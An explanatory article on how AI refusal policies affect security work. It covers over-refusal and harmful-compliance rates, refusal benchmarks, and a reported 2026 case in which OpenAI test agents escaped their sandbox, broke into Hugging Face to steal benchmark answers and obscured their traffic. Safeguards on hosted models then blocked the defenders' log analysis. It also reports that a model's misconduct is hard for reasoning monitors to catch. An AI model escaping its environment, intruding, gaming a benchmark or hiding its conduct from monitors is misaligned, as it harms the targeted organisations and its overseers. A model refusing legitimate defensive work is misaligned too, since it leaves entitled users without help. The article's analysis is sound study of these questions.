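# Choosing among AI models with different refusal policies for security work

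## What are differently aligned models, and what makes a model refuse?

Differently aligned models are AI models that their developers trained to different standards of behaviour. In security work, what a model refuses to do matters most, because one model may explain something that another of similar ability refuses to discuss. Many security teams and software developers therefore now keep several models available.

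An analyst who finds an unfamiliar program on a company laptop might copy out part of its code and ask a model how the program restarts after a reboot. Security people call this persistence, and someone has to understand it before anyone can clean the laptop. A criminal who wants to build the same trick into new malware would ask the same question in the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals at a student cyber-defence competition, gives almost the same example, in which attackers and defenders both ask "how does this persistence mechanism work?" and only their purposes differ.

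Many requests in security work are dual-use, meaning that the answer can serve both defence and attack. A person can state a purpose, but it may not be the real one. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for the same actions: search cloud storage for files that seem to hold passwords, copy them elsewhere and clear the logs. Only the opening lines differed, and all three models refused one version and complied with the other. The stated purpose therefore does sway models, although Linder and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably deduce the real purpose from the request alone.

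### Weights, hosts and harnesses

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these numbers, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters and is a download of about 61 gigabytes. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. They also stress that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one.

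A hosted model runs on its provider's machines. Users reach it through a website or a programming interface, and the provider can filter or monitor what they send and receive, or withdraw access. Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on machines the user controls. By OpenAI's figures, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes. The largest open-weight models need much more hardware and skill. Users can also rent access to an open-weight model that another company runs, but that company can add its own filters and rules.

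Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Anyone who has the model's weights can do it, for instance to teach the model one company's log formats. It can also change what the model refuses, sometimes unintentionally.

A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. A person in a chat window sees a refusal and can look for help elsewhere, but Campbell and colleagues argue that an automated job may fail silently and report the task as complete while the machine is still exposed. This is plausible, but their data don't test it because they consist of single exchanges with no harness.

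### Three causes of a blocked request

When an analyst's question goes unanswered, the cause may be the model, the software around it, or the terms of the analyst's account.

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers usually start with a refusal policy, a set of written rules on which requests the model should decline, and then train the model on examples that follow it. In the simplest form, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to associate certain wording in those requests with refusing, and some of that wording is harmless. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a routine question about stopping a program but shares its verb with harmful requests. Training harder against harmful requests can also make the model refuse more of the harmless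 ones that resemble them.

A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor outside the model. Many are classifiers, which are themselves AI models. Anthropic builds its classifiers from specially prompted or fine-tuned versions of its Claude models, and they check for particular kinds of violation during the main conversation. A safeguard can therefore leave an analyst with no answer even when the main model might have answered in full. Safeguards don't always produce a visible refusal. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company may block the output, route the request to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. Rerouting is a particular problem for a security team, because the team can easily mistake a weak answer from the substitute model for the best the first model could do.

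A filter can also block work that the policy behind it allows. In July 2026, Anthropic described the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model. It listed malware reverse engineering (working out what a captured program does) among the benign uses that the classifiers should let through, and malware development among the prohibited ones. But it also described a "safety margin", a band of requests, many of them benign, that it blocks to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. It made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The policy therefore permits the analyst's question, but the classifiers can still block it. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, warns users that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

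Account and access rules depend on who is asking. A provider can ban a user, reserve a model for certain customers, or relax its filters for security professionals whose identity it has checked (vetted access). The same question can therefore go through from one account and fail from another. An account's status can also change how the model itself behaves. GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals cover more dual-use requests for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

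### What a download leaves behind

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so anyone who runs the model also gets its trained refusals. The gpt-oss models, for example, follow OpenAI's safety policies by default on any hardware. The weights don't include the safeguards that the provider ran around the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, classifiers and bans among these safeguards, since they all require control over access to the model. OpenAI similarly warned that some businesses deploying gpt-oss will have to rebuild the protections that come with its hosted service, and that OpenAI cannot revoke access to the model.

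A self-hosted model can still refuse the analyst, but no outside company will stop the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case where an outside company did stop the incident responders' work.

The refusals that do come with a model's weights are not very firm. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but accepted them within a few repeat attempts. Anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training altogether. A developer may ship a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial for the user to disable. A team can also add restrictions. For example, OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that a self-hosting organisation can place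 in front of any model it runs.

### Two error rates

A model can go wrong by refusing a legitimate request or by carrying out a harmful one, and each error has its own fraction:

- Over-refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests
- Harmful compliance rate = harmful requests carried out ÷ all harmful requests

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability that it produces unsafe output when given a toxic one. The rates are measured on different sets of prompts, so you can't calculate either rate from a total count of refusals. A model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

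An invented example shows how lowering one rate can raise the other. Three versions of one model, which differ only in how readily they refuse, receive the same ten requests, six legitimate and four harmful.

| Request | Sender | Lenient | Middling | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this firewall rule do? | Administrator | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Summarise last night's failed logins | Administrator | Answers | Answers | Answers |
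| Fix this known flaw in our web form | Developer | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Check this code for security flaws | Owner of the code | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Check this code for security flaws | Thief of the code (harmful) | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| How does this program survive a restart? | Analyst | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| How does this program survive a restart? | Malware writer (harmful) | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
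| Write an exploit for our own test server | Authorised tester | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Write an exploit for a rival's server | Intruder (harmful) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Write ransomware | Extortionist (harmful) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Over-refusal rate** | | 0/6 = 0% | 2/6 = 33% | 3/6 = 50% |
| **Harmful compliance rate** | | 2/4 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% |

Each step towards strictness stops one more harmful request but also blocks legitimate work. Some of those wrongful refusals come from poor judgement. A more discerning model could help the tester with the test server and still refuse the intruder. If the tester is telling the truth about whose server it is, this would cut the middling version's over-refusal rate from 33% to 17% without changing its harmful compliance rate. But the analyst and the malware writer word their requests identically, so even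 a discerning model can't tell them apart from the message alone. A developer who wants to serve one and stop the other needs information from outside the message.

The trade-off applies to a single model with a fixed ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. It need not hold across different models. Al Hasan and Biswas measured 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On a benchmark of borderline prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the benign prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% and complied with 11.7%. The prompts covered sensitive subjects in general, such as hate speech, so the results are weak evidence about malware analysis in particular. But they show that a team cannot infer how safe a model is from how often it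 refuses.

Both rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Campbell and colleagues count flat denials, denials with an explanation, and generic guidance that avoids any usable detail. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human raters likewise marked an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. A narrower definition would count fewer refusals for the same model. Harmful compliance is even harder to score. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI models grade the same responses, the graders' over-refusal figures were very close, but their harmful compliance figures were far apart.

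Tests also differ in which layer they cover. The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran on the model without its system-level safeguards. Such results measure only trained behaviour, so a customer whose requests also go through the filters may be blocked more often than the results suggest.

### What "aligned" means here

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or society at large. In the phrase "differently aligned models", the word refers more narrowly to the standards of behaviour that a developer trained into a model, chiefly its standards for refusing. Refusing less does not by itself make a model better or worse aligned in other respects. Developers test separately whether it stays within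 its assigned task, leaves alone files it has no permission to touch, and ignores hostile instructions planted in a web page.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows that these properties can change in different directions. It refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and handled harmful ones more safely. OpenAI measured its resistance to instructions hidden in third-party content at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But its misconduct is harder for a monitor to catch, because its written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

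## When have security teams had to change models in the middle of their work?

The best-documented case comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. An AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026, and the hosted models its security team first tried would not analyse the evidence. The team finished the investigation with an open-weight model on its own machines. Others reported similar trouble that summer, mostly in less urgent work.

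### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruder came from OpenAI, although nobody at Hugging Face knew this at the time. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems built from real software flaws (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, DeepLearning.AI). OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had reduced the models' refusals on cyber tasks and left out its usual classifiers to see their full ability. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to steal them.

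Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, dating from 9 to 13 July. The earliest took place on other companies' machines. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to an analysis by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion, but during the attack the alerts didn't get a high enough priority and nobody connected them. The security team cut off the agent's network access on 13 July.

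The team then had to work out what the agent had done. It had retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside machine the agent used as a base, and it matched them against its own platform's logs. There were far too many entries to read by hand. The team also had to work quickly, because a stolen password or access key keeps working until someone revokes it. Until the team knew which ones the agent had taken, it had to guess which to revoke, or revoke them all.

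Hugging Face tried hosted models first, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, did not name the models. Its fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to both noze and the security newsletter tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*, it names Claude Opus and Fable, both Anthropic models. In an early comment, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. He found it infuriating that Hugging Face couldn't turn to OpenAI's models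 for help against an OpenAI attack. tl;dr sec points out that the timeline doesn't mention any refusals by OpenAI models, though the newsletter's author works at OpenAI and so has an interest in the point.

The accounts differ on what stopped the work. Hugging Face wrote that guardrails blocked its requests, which sounds like filters outside the model, while tl;dr sec wrote that the models refused. The remedy depends on which it was, because a provider can lift a filter for a trusted customer more easily than it can remove a refusal trained into the model. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 allowed malware reverse engineering, so at least with that model, Hugging Face probably ran into the deliberately wide safety margin rather than a rule against its work.

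### What the replacement model did

The team moved the job to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Hugging Face ran a quantised version, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory.

Analysis agents built on GLM-5.2 went through the whole log to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials that the attacking agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The attacking agent had scrambled much of its traffic, and GLM-5.2 helped decode it. This mattered because, by noze's account, a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets, such as access keys. The team also used the model to build an interface for browsing the attacking agent's actions. Everything ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials went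 to another company.

Hugging Face said that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but this compares GLM-5.2 with ordinary practice, not with what Claude might have done if it had accepted the job. The loss of quality may have been small. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that rated GLM-5.2 on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The team was also lucky with its timing, because Z.ai had released the model only in mid-June.

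According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agent reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. It also read some records of search queries. The agent gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes.

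Even with a cooperative model, the team could not interpret everything in the log. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the training organisation SANS and a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, describes it as cluttered with the agent's monologues and bits of benchmark code. Some of that code looked just like real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Because the team could not tell them apart, it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

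### How much did the block cost?

Some coverage makes the block sound worse than it was. The headline of Forlini's Fortune article says American models' guardrails stymied the company's defence, and the article credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack. In Hugging Face's own account, a separate monitoring system flagged the attack, and the block came later, during log analysis. The safeguards therefore hindered the investigation, but the disclosure gives no sign that they let the agent stay longer.

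It also doesn't state how much time the team lost, but the dates give a rough limit. The agent's last recorded action was on 13 July, and Hugging Face published its first findings on 16 July. If the team started the analysis once it had the complete log, the failed attempts, the switch and the first results all fit into three days. The team may have lost only hours to the block itself. A smaller company without hardware that could run such a model could have lost much more time.

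According to OpenAI's statement, which supports part of this story, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the damage and reconstruct the attack with open models when OpenAI's staff made contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its vetted access programme, but too late for the first round of analysis. Lee advises testing a capable open-weight model before an emergency, because he thinks a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a working fallback model.

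Hugging Face drew much the same lesson and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure. But it wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter. He told Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged during an incident, and that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, and he has opposed government restrictions on them before. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, soon used the case to argue against limits on American models.

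### The OpenWorker review

Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the education company Coursera, had a similar experience during a routine security review. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), a letter by Ng, describes the review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent his team had released about a week earlier. OpenWorker produces documents, sends messages and updates calendars, so a flaw in it could expose a lot of private information. The team regularly asks coding agents to look for such flaws.

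This time two of them would not finish. OpenAI's harness, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did what Ng calls a decent job of mapping the ways an attacker might get in, then refused to go further. Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, was running Fable 5. Its safeguards flagged the request, and it apparently offered to continue with a less capable model. Ng's team completed the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese developer Moonshot).

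However, the team changed the harness as well as the model. It ran the open models in OpenWorker itself, which is also a harness, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from each change. A harness adds its own instructions and splits the job into parts, and either could affect whether a model refuses. Running the open models inside Codex, or GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenWorker, would have helped separate the two effects.

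The letter also does not list the flaws that the open models found. Ng writes that the review let his team "gain confidence in the security of our system", but a review that missed serious flaws could have had the same effect. Since the team did not accept the offer of a weaker hosted model, nobody knows whether that model would have been good enough.

Ng says he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. He has a point, since the owners are the ones who can fix them. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could download it and make the same request. Ng answers that attackers already have capable agents, and that it is better for the owners to find a flaw first. That argument is weaker if the models that refused are better at finding flaws than anything attackers can use freely.

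In an earlier letter about the Hugging Face case, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he accepted that models should refuse to give detailed directions for self-harm or to help with clearly criminal acts. But he has a stake in the outcome. OpenWorker is his own project, and in the letter about the review he also urges readers to keep defending open-weight models in Washington and the state capitals.

### Complaints from practitioners

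The other reports from that summer are shorter, and most concern the hosted model handing work to a weaker one. Fable falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 when a request sets off its safeguards. Matt Suiche, a veteran security researcher, complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that this happened even when he asked for secure code. Writing secure code is ordinary good practice for any programmer, but in his experience Fable treated the request as security work. He thought the safeguards reacted to keywords, so any security term could set them off.

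When Willison asked Fable 5 to proofread his article on the Hugging Face incident, it also switched him to a less capable model. The article discusses break-ins and exploits at length, but correcting its spelling would not help anyone attack a computer. His experience fits Suiche's guess, though neither man could see how the safeguards worked. Anthropic builds its classifiers from language models, so they probably don't use a literal list of forbidden words, but they can still give too much weight to vocabulary.

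A report summarised in OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* found that guardrails were hindering network defenders and also researchers who attack systems professionally with the owner's permission. These researchers are in a harder position than Hugging Face, because an incident responder wants to understand an attack that has already happened, while a penetration tester (someone hired to break into a client's systems and report the weaknesses) may need a new attack that works. A provider therefore has more reason to refuse the tester, even one with a signed contract.

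Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* names the friction that arises when safeguards built for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. It advises organisations to track how often their models refuse, but says most security teams can't realistically run a top-tier model in-house because of the computing power and expertise required. If that is right, many teams could not do what Hugging Face did and would have to settle for a smaller model or another hosted one.

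### How the cases compare

| Case | Task | Kind of block | Replacement | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Analysing the log of an intrusion | Requests to Claude Opus and Fable blocked | Self-hosted GLM-5.2 | No figure; the analysis then took hours |
| OpenWorker | Reviewing the team's own code | GPT-5.6 Sol stopped partway; Fable 5 offered a weaker model | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in another harness | No figure |
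| Suiche | Writing secure code | Moved to a weaker model | Claude Opus 4.8 | None mentioned |
| Willison | Proofreading an article | Moved to a weaker model | A less capable Claude model | None mentioned |

Only Hugging Face was dealing with an emergency. Ng's team could have waited a week for permission to continue, though any flaws would have stayed in place longer. Suiche and Willison could still get an answer from a weaker model, and the difference may hardly matter for proofreading. A fallback model from the same provider can fail for the same reason as the first, so it might not have helped Hugging Face, where the safeguards blocked Claude Opus as well as Fable.

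Most articles about the Hugging Face incident retell the company's two publications, so the story also rests on fewer witnesses than the number of articles suggests. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* (2026) shows that the post-mortem Lee helped to write draws on a firsthand account from the response team, which also reviewed it. When noze published its reading of the timeline, no outside forensic investigator had confirmed it. OpenAI had worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, since the early days of its response to check what its models did. By 29 July it was also working with two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Those reviews concern the attack, not why Claude blocked the log. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't reproduce the blocked requests either, so an outsider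 can't repeat them to see whether different wording or a smaller extract from the log would have got through.

Several of the people drawing lessons from the case stand to gain from those lessons. They include Delangue, Ng and Mari DeGrazia, an incident-response specialist who teaches a course on using local models for forensic work. Her article for SANS (DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*) recommends such models for their privacy, cost and freedom from providers' restrictions, but advises against relying on them alone because hosted models are usually the best available. Such interests affect which stories people choose to tell and what they conclude from them, but don't make the accounts false. OpenAI, which has no obvious reason to promote a rival's open model, confirmed that Hugging Face was using one.

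The cases also come from an unusual few months. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards were sound. Both companies had strong reasons to block too much rather than too little, so the safeguards in July may have been stricter than those before or since. Even for that period, the cases don't show how common the problem was, because a team whose hosted model analyzes its logs without refusing has no reason to write about it.

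## How often do models refuse legitimate defenders, and what sets the refusals off?

How often models refuse depends mostly on the task. In tests from 2026, leading hosted models almost never refused to investigate an attack from its logs. Five of them refused between 1% and 49% of requests to find a flaw in a piece of code, and all five refused every request to demonstrate a known flaw. The study closest to defenders' everyday questions found a refusal rate of 12.2%, but its models date from 2024.

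### Questions from a student competition

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI models, published that study in March 2026. Their dataset holds 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, each a single question with its answer. In this US contest, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers counted every question as legitimate because the whole event was a sanctioned exercise.

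The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), GPT-4o (OpenAI) and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (Meta). The published rates combine flat denials (hard refusals), denials with an explanation (soft refusals) and vague guidance (degraded assistance), so they don't show how many students still got something useful.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
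| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With an offensive term / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| With an offensive term and authorisation / with the term only | 50.0% / 28.7% |

An "offensive term" is any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". A statement of authorisation is a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side), "authorized" or "our network".

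Claude's refusal rate was three times Llama's, but with only one model per developer, we can't conclude much about hosted and open-weight models in general. Developers have since replaced all three models and added filters around the hosted ones, so the rates are out of date.

The ranking of tasks is also uncertain, because Campbell and colleagues give no counts per task. Malware analysis is near the top, as expected. System hardening, which means changing a machine's settings to make it harder to break into, has the highest refusal rate, 43.8%, although it needs little of the attacker's vocabulary. That rate could mean 7 refusals in 16 requests or 70 in 160, and only the larger sample would make hardening's first place convincing.

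### Small groups behind the largest figures

For the offensive terms and the statements of authorisation, the published rates are enough to work out the size of each group. If *p* is the share of prompts with an offensive term, the two rates must combine to give the overall one:

30.5*p* + 11.2(1 − *p*) = 12.2, so *p* = 1.0 ÷ 19.3 ≈ 5%

That is about 120 prompts, of which the models refused about 36. The same calculation for authorisation gives 0.6 ÷ 10.2, or about 6%, which is roughly 140 prompts, with about 30 refusals. The study's most striking figure, the 50% refusal rate for prompts with both features, rests on about ten prompts and five refusals, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

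The gap for offensive terms is too large to be chance. But the prompts with and without such terms are different questions, although Campbell and colleagues call them "semantically equivalent". A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from one who doesn't, and the models may have reacted to that difference.

The researchers came closer to a matched comparison for authorisation. They had a language model rewrite prompts to remove the statement of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from about 30 refusals to about 19. This suggests that stating authorisation made refusals somewhat more likely. However, the appendix describes rewriting prompts that a model had already refused. Models' responses vary between attempts, so some of those prompts might have been accepted on a second try without any rewriting, and the study doesn't report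 resubmitting them unchanged as a control. The rewriting also changed other words in the one example that the researchers print.

That example is a request for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. The request was legitimate within the competition, but the message alone gave some reason for caution, so not every refusal in the 12.2% was a failure of judgement.

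### Errors in counting

The researchers used a program that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase such as "I can't help" or "against my guidelines". To check the program, three of the researchers read 200 answers. They agreed well with one another, and their verdict matched the program's in 80% of cases. However, they marked only 35% of the answers as refusals, while the program marked 50%.

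These figures imply that 35 of the 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. The false alarms probably occur because the list of phrases includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a good explanation of a piece of malware might contain. If so, these errors are concentrated in the groups where the study found the highest refusal rates.

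The overall refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues report may be roughly right, even if the program flagged many of the wrong answers. They describe the 200 answers as a random sample, but the program flagged half of them and only 12.2% of the full dataset, so flagged answers must have been overrepresented. If the sample held equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, each drawn at random, then about 190 of the 291 flagged answers were real refusals, and the program missed about 105 among the other 2,099. Together these make up about 12% of the dataset, so the overall rate isn't necessarily an upper bound, as the paper concludes it is. The estimate of missed refusals is shaky because it rests on five answers.

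The study also doesn't show how refusals affected the teams' performance. Its methods section mentions comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result.

### What the prediction test shows about the trigger

To find out what sets refusals off, Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a prompt whether a model would refuse it. They scored each classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

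A classifier that predicted refusals only from whether a prompt contained an offensive term or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572, barely better than guessing. One that used embeddings scored 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Using only the identity of the model that answered gave 0.623, and using only the task category gave 0.569. The last figure suggests that tasks with very high refusal rates made up a small part of the data.

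Offensive terms nearly triple the refusal rate but hardly help to predict a refusal, because few prompts contain them. About 255 of the 291 refusals came from prompts with none of the eleven words, so a short list of alarming words cannot have been the main trigger. Refused prompts also clustered. Of the ten prompts most similar to a refused one, the models had refused 32.7% on average, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one.

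Campbell and colleagues infer that the models had learned to refuse a region of text close to harmful requests, and that defenders' questions often fall inside it. That fits how refusal training works. But an embedding also reflects vocabulary, including words such as "malware" and "ransomware" that are missing from the list of eleven. The test is therefore evidence against a short list of keywords as the explanation for the refusals, but a longer list could still explain much of the result. The researchers also did not measure how close the prompts were to actual harmful requests, and they leave open what the boundary represents.

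### From borderline questions to working agents

Meta's earlier *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) introduced a "false refusal rate" for security, measured with harmless prompts written to look malicious. Requests for help with port scanning, which means checking which services a machine offers to the network, can be legitimate or not. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the prompts, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. Every prompt was borderline by design, so these rates don't measure how often models refuse requests in ordinary work.

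Later work has mostly measured how often models comply with malicious requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts, credits *CyberSecEval 2* with formalising the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but does not cover false refusals.

None of the 2026 tests below puts real defenders' questions to current models, so their results can't be compared with the 12.2%. Most give an agent a long task in a harness, and they count refusals in other ways. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) detects refusals from typical refusal phrases and from the signal a provider sends when its filter stops an answer, but ignores the phrases if the agent is still using its tools. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) also records the provider's signals, but avoids guessing from phrases by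 telling the model to print a fixed marker whenever it declines for safety reasons. Neither method catches an agent that quietly does less than it could, which Campbell and colleagues would call degraded assistance.

### Investigating an attack and carrying one out

Kassianik and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that refusals depend on the task. They gave the same models defensive and offensive work in the same framework. The defensive work was 31 questions about a website defacement and a ransomware infection, which the agent answered by searching security logs. The offensive work was 39 hacking challenges against practice targets. Each model did all the work three times, and the table shows how many runs included a refusal.

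| Model | Investigation (93 runs) | Hacking challenges (117 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 0 |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from runs made before OpenAI verified the researchers' account. Fable 5 refused every hacking challenge before using any tools, but it earned 88.4% of the available points on the investigation.

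*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another incident-response test, gave 23 models disk images from ten compromised machines and asked for a report and a repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 72.4%, so here too refusals cannot have stopped most of its work.

These results seem to conflict with Hugging Face's experience in the same month as the Kassianik test, when safeguards on Claude models blocked an investigation. The form of the evidence may explain the difference. An agent that searches a log database sees a few records at a time, while Hugging Face's requests contained large amounts of real attack code. The benchmark's logs are also old and public. A model that passes such a test may still refuse raw evidence from a new attack.

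Results also vary between tests of similar work. In *MobileCybench* (2026), where agents score only if they trigger the vulnerabilities they find, the provider's safeguards intervened in 25.0% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Claude Opus 5. Safeguards never intervened in 91 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model refused 106 of the 117 hacking challenges. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the others in a different harness, OpenCode, so the gap between developers may partly reflect the software or the type of account. Interventions did not always end the work, since Opus 5 still triggered the vulnerability in 7 of its 42 affected runs.

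### Finding a flaw and proving it

Looking for flaws in one's own code, as Ng's team wanted to do with OpenWorker, falls between investigation and attack. Saebo and colleagues tested models on this kind of work in November 2026, using 430 pieces of vulnerable software. In separate sessions, they asked each model to find and explain a vulnerability, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that a known flaw is real), and to write an exploit that uses the flaw to do damage.

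All analysis counted as safe, and all exploits as risky. Three security experts judged the proofs of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving one. A proof of concept that only crashes a program leaves most of the work, while one that runs any command the attacker chooses leaves almost none. By this measure, 157 of the 430 counted as safe. To check the dividing line, the researchers gave two models working proofs of concept and asked them to build exploits. The riskiest proofs of concept raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27.

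Five of the seven hosted models refused every proof of concept and every exploit. They refused between 28% and 62% of all safe requests. Much of that comes from the 157 safe proofs of concept, which make up 27% of the safe requests. Of the other 430 safe requests, which asked only for analysis, GPT-6 Astra refused 5 (1%), GPT-5.6 Sol about 24%, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 49%. The three open-weight models in the test each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests.

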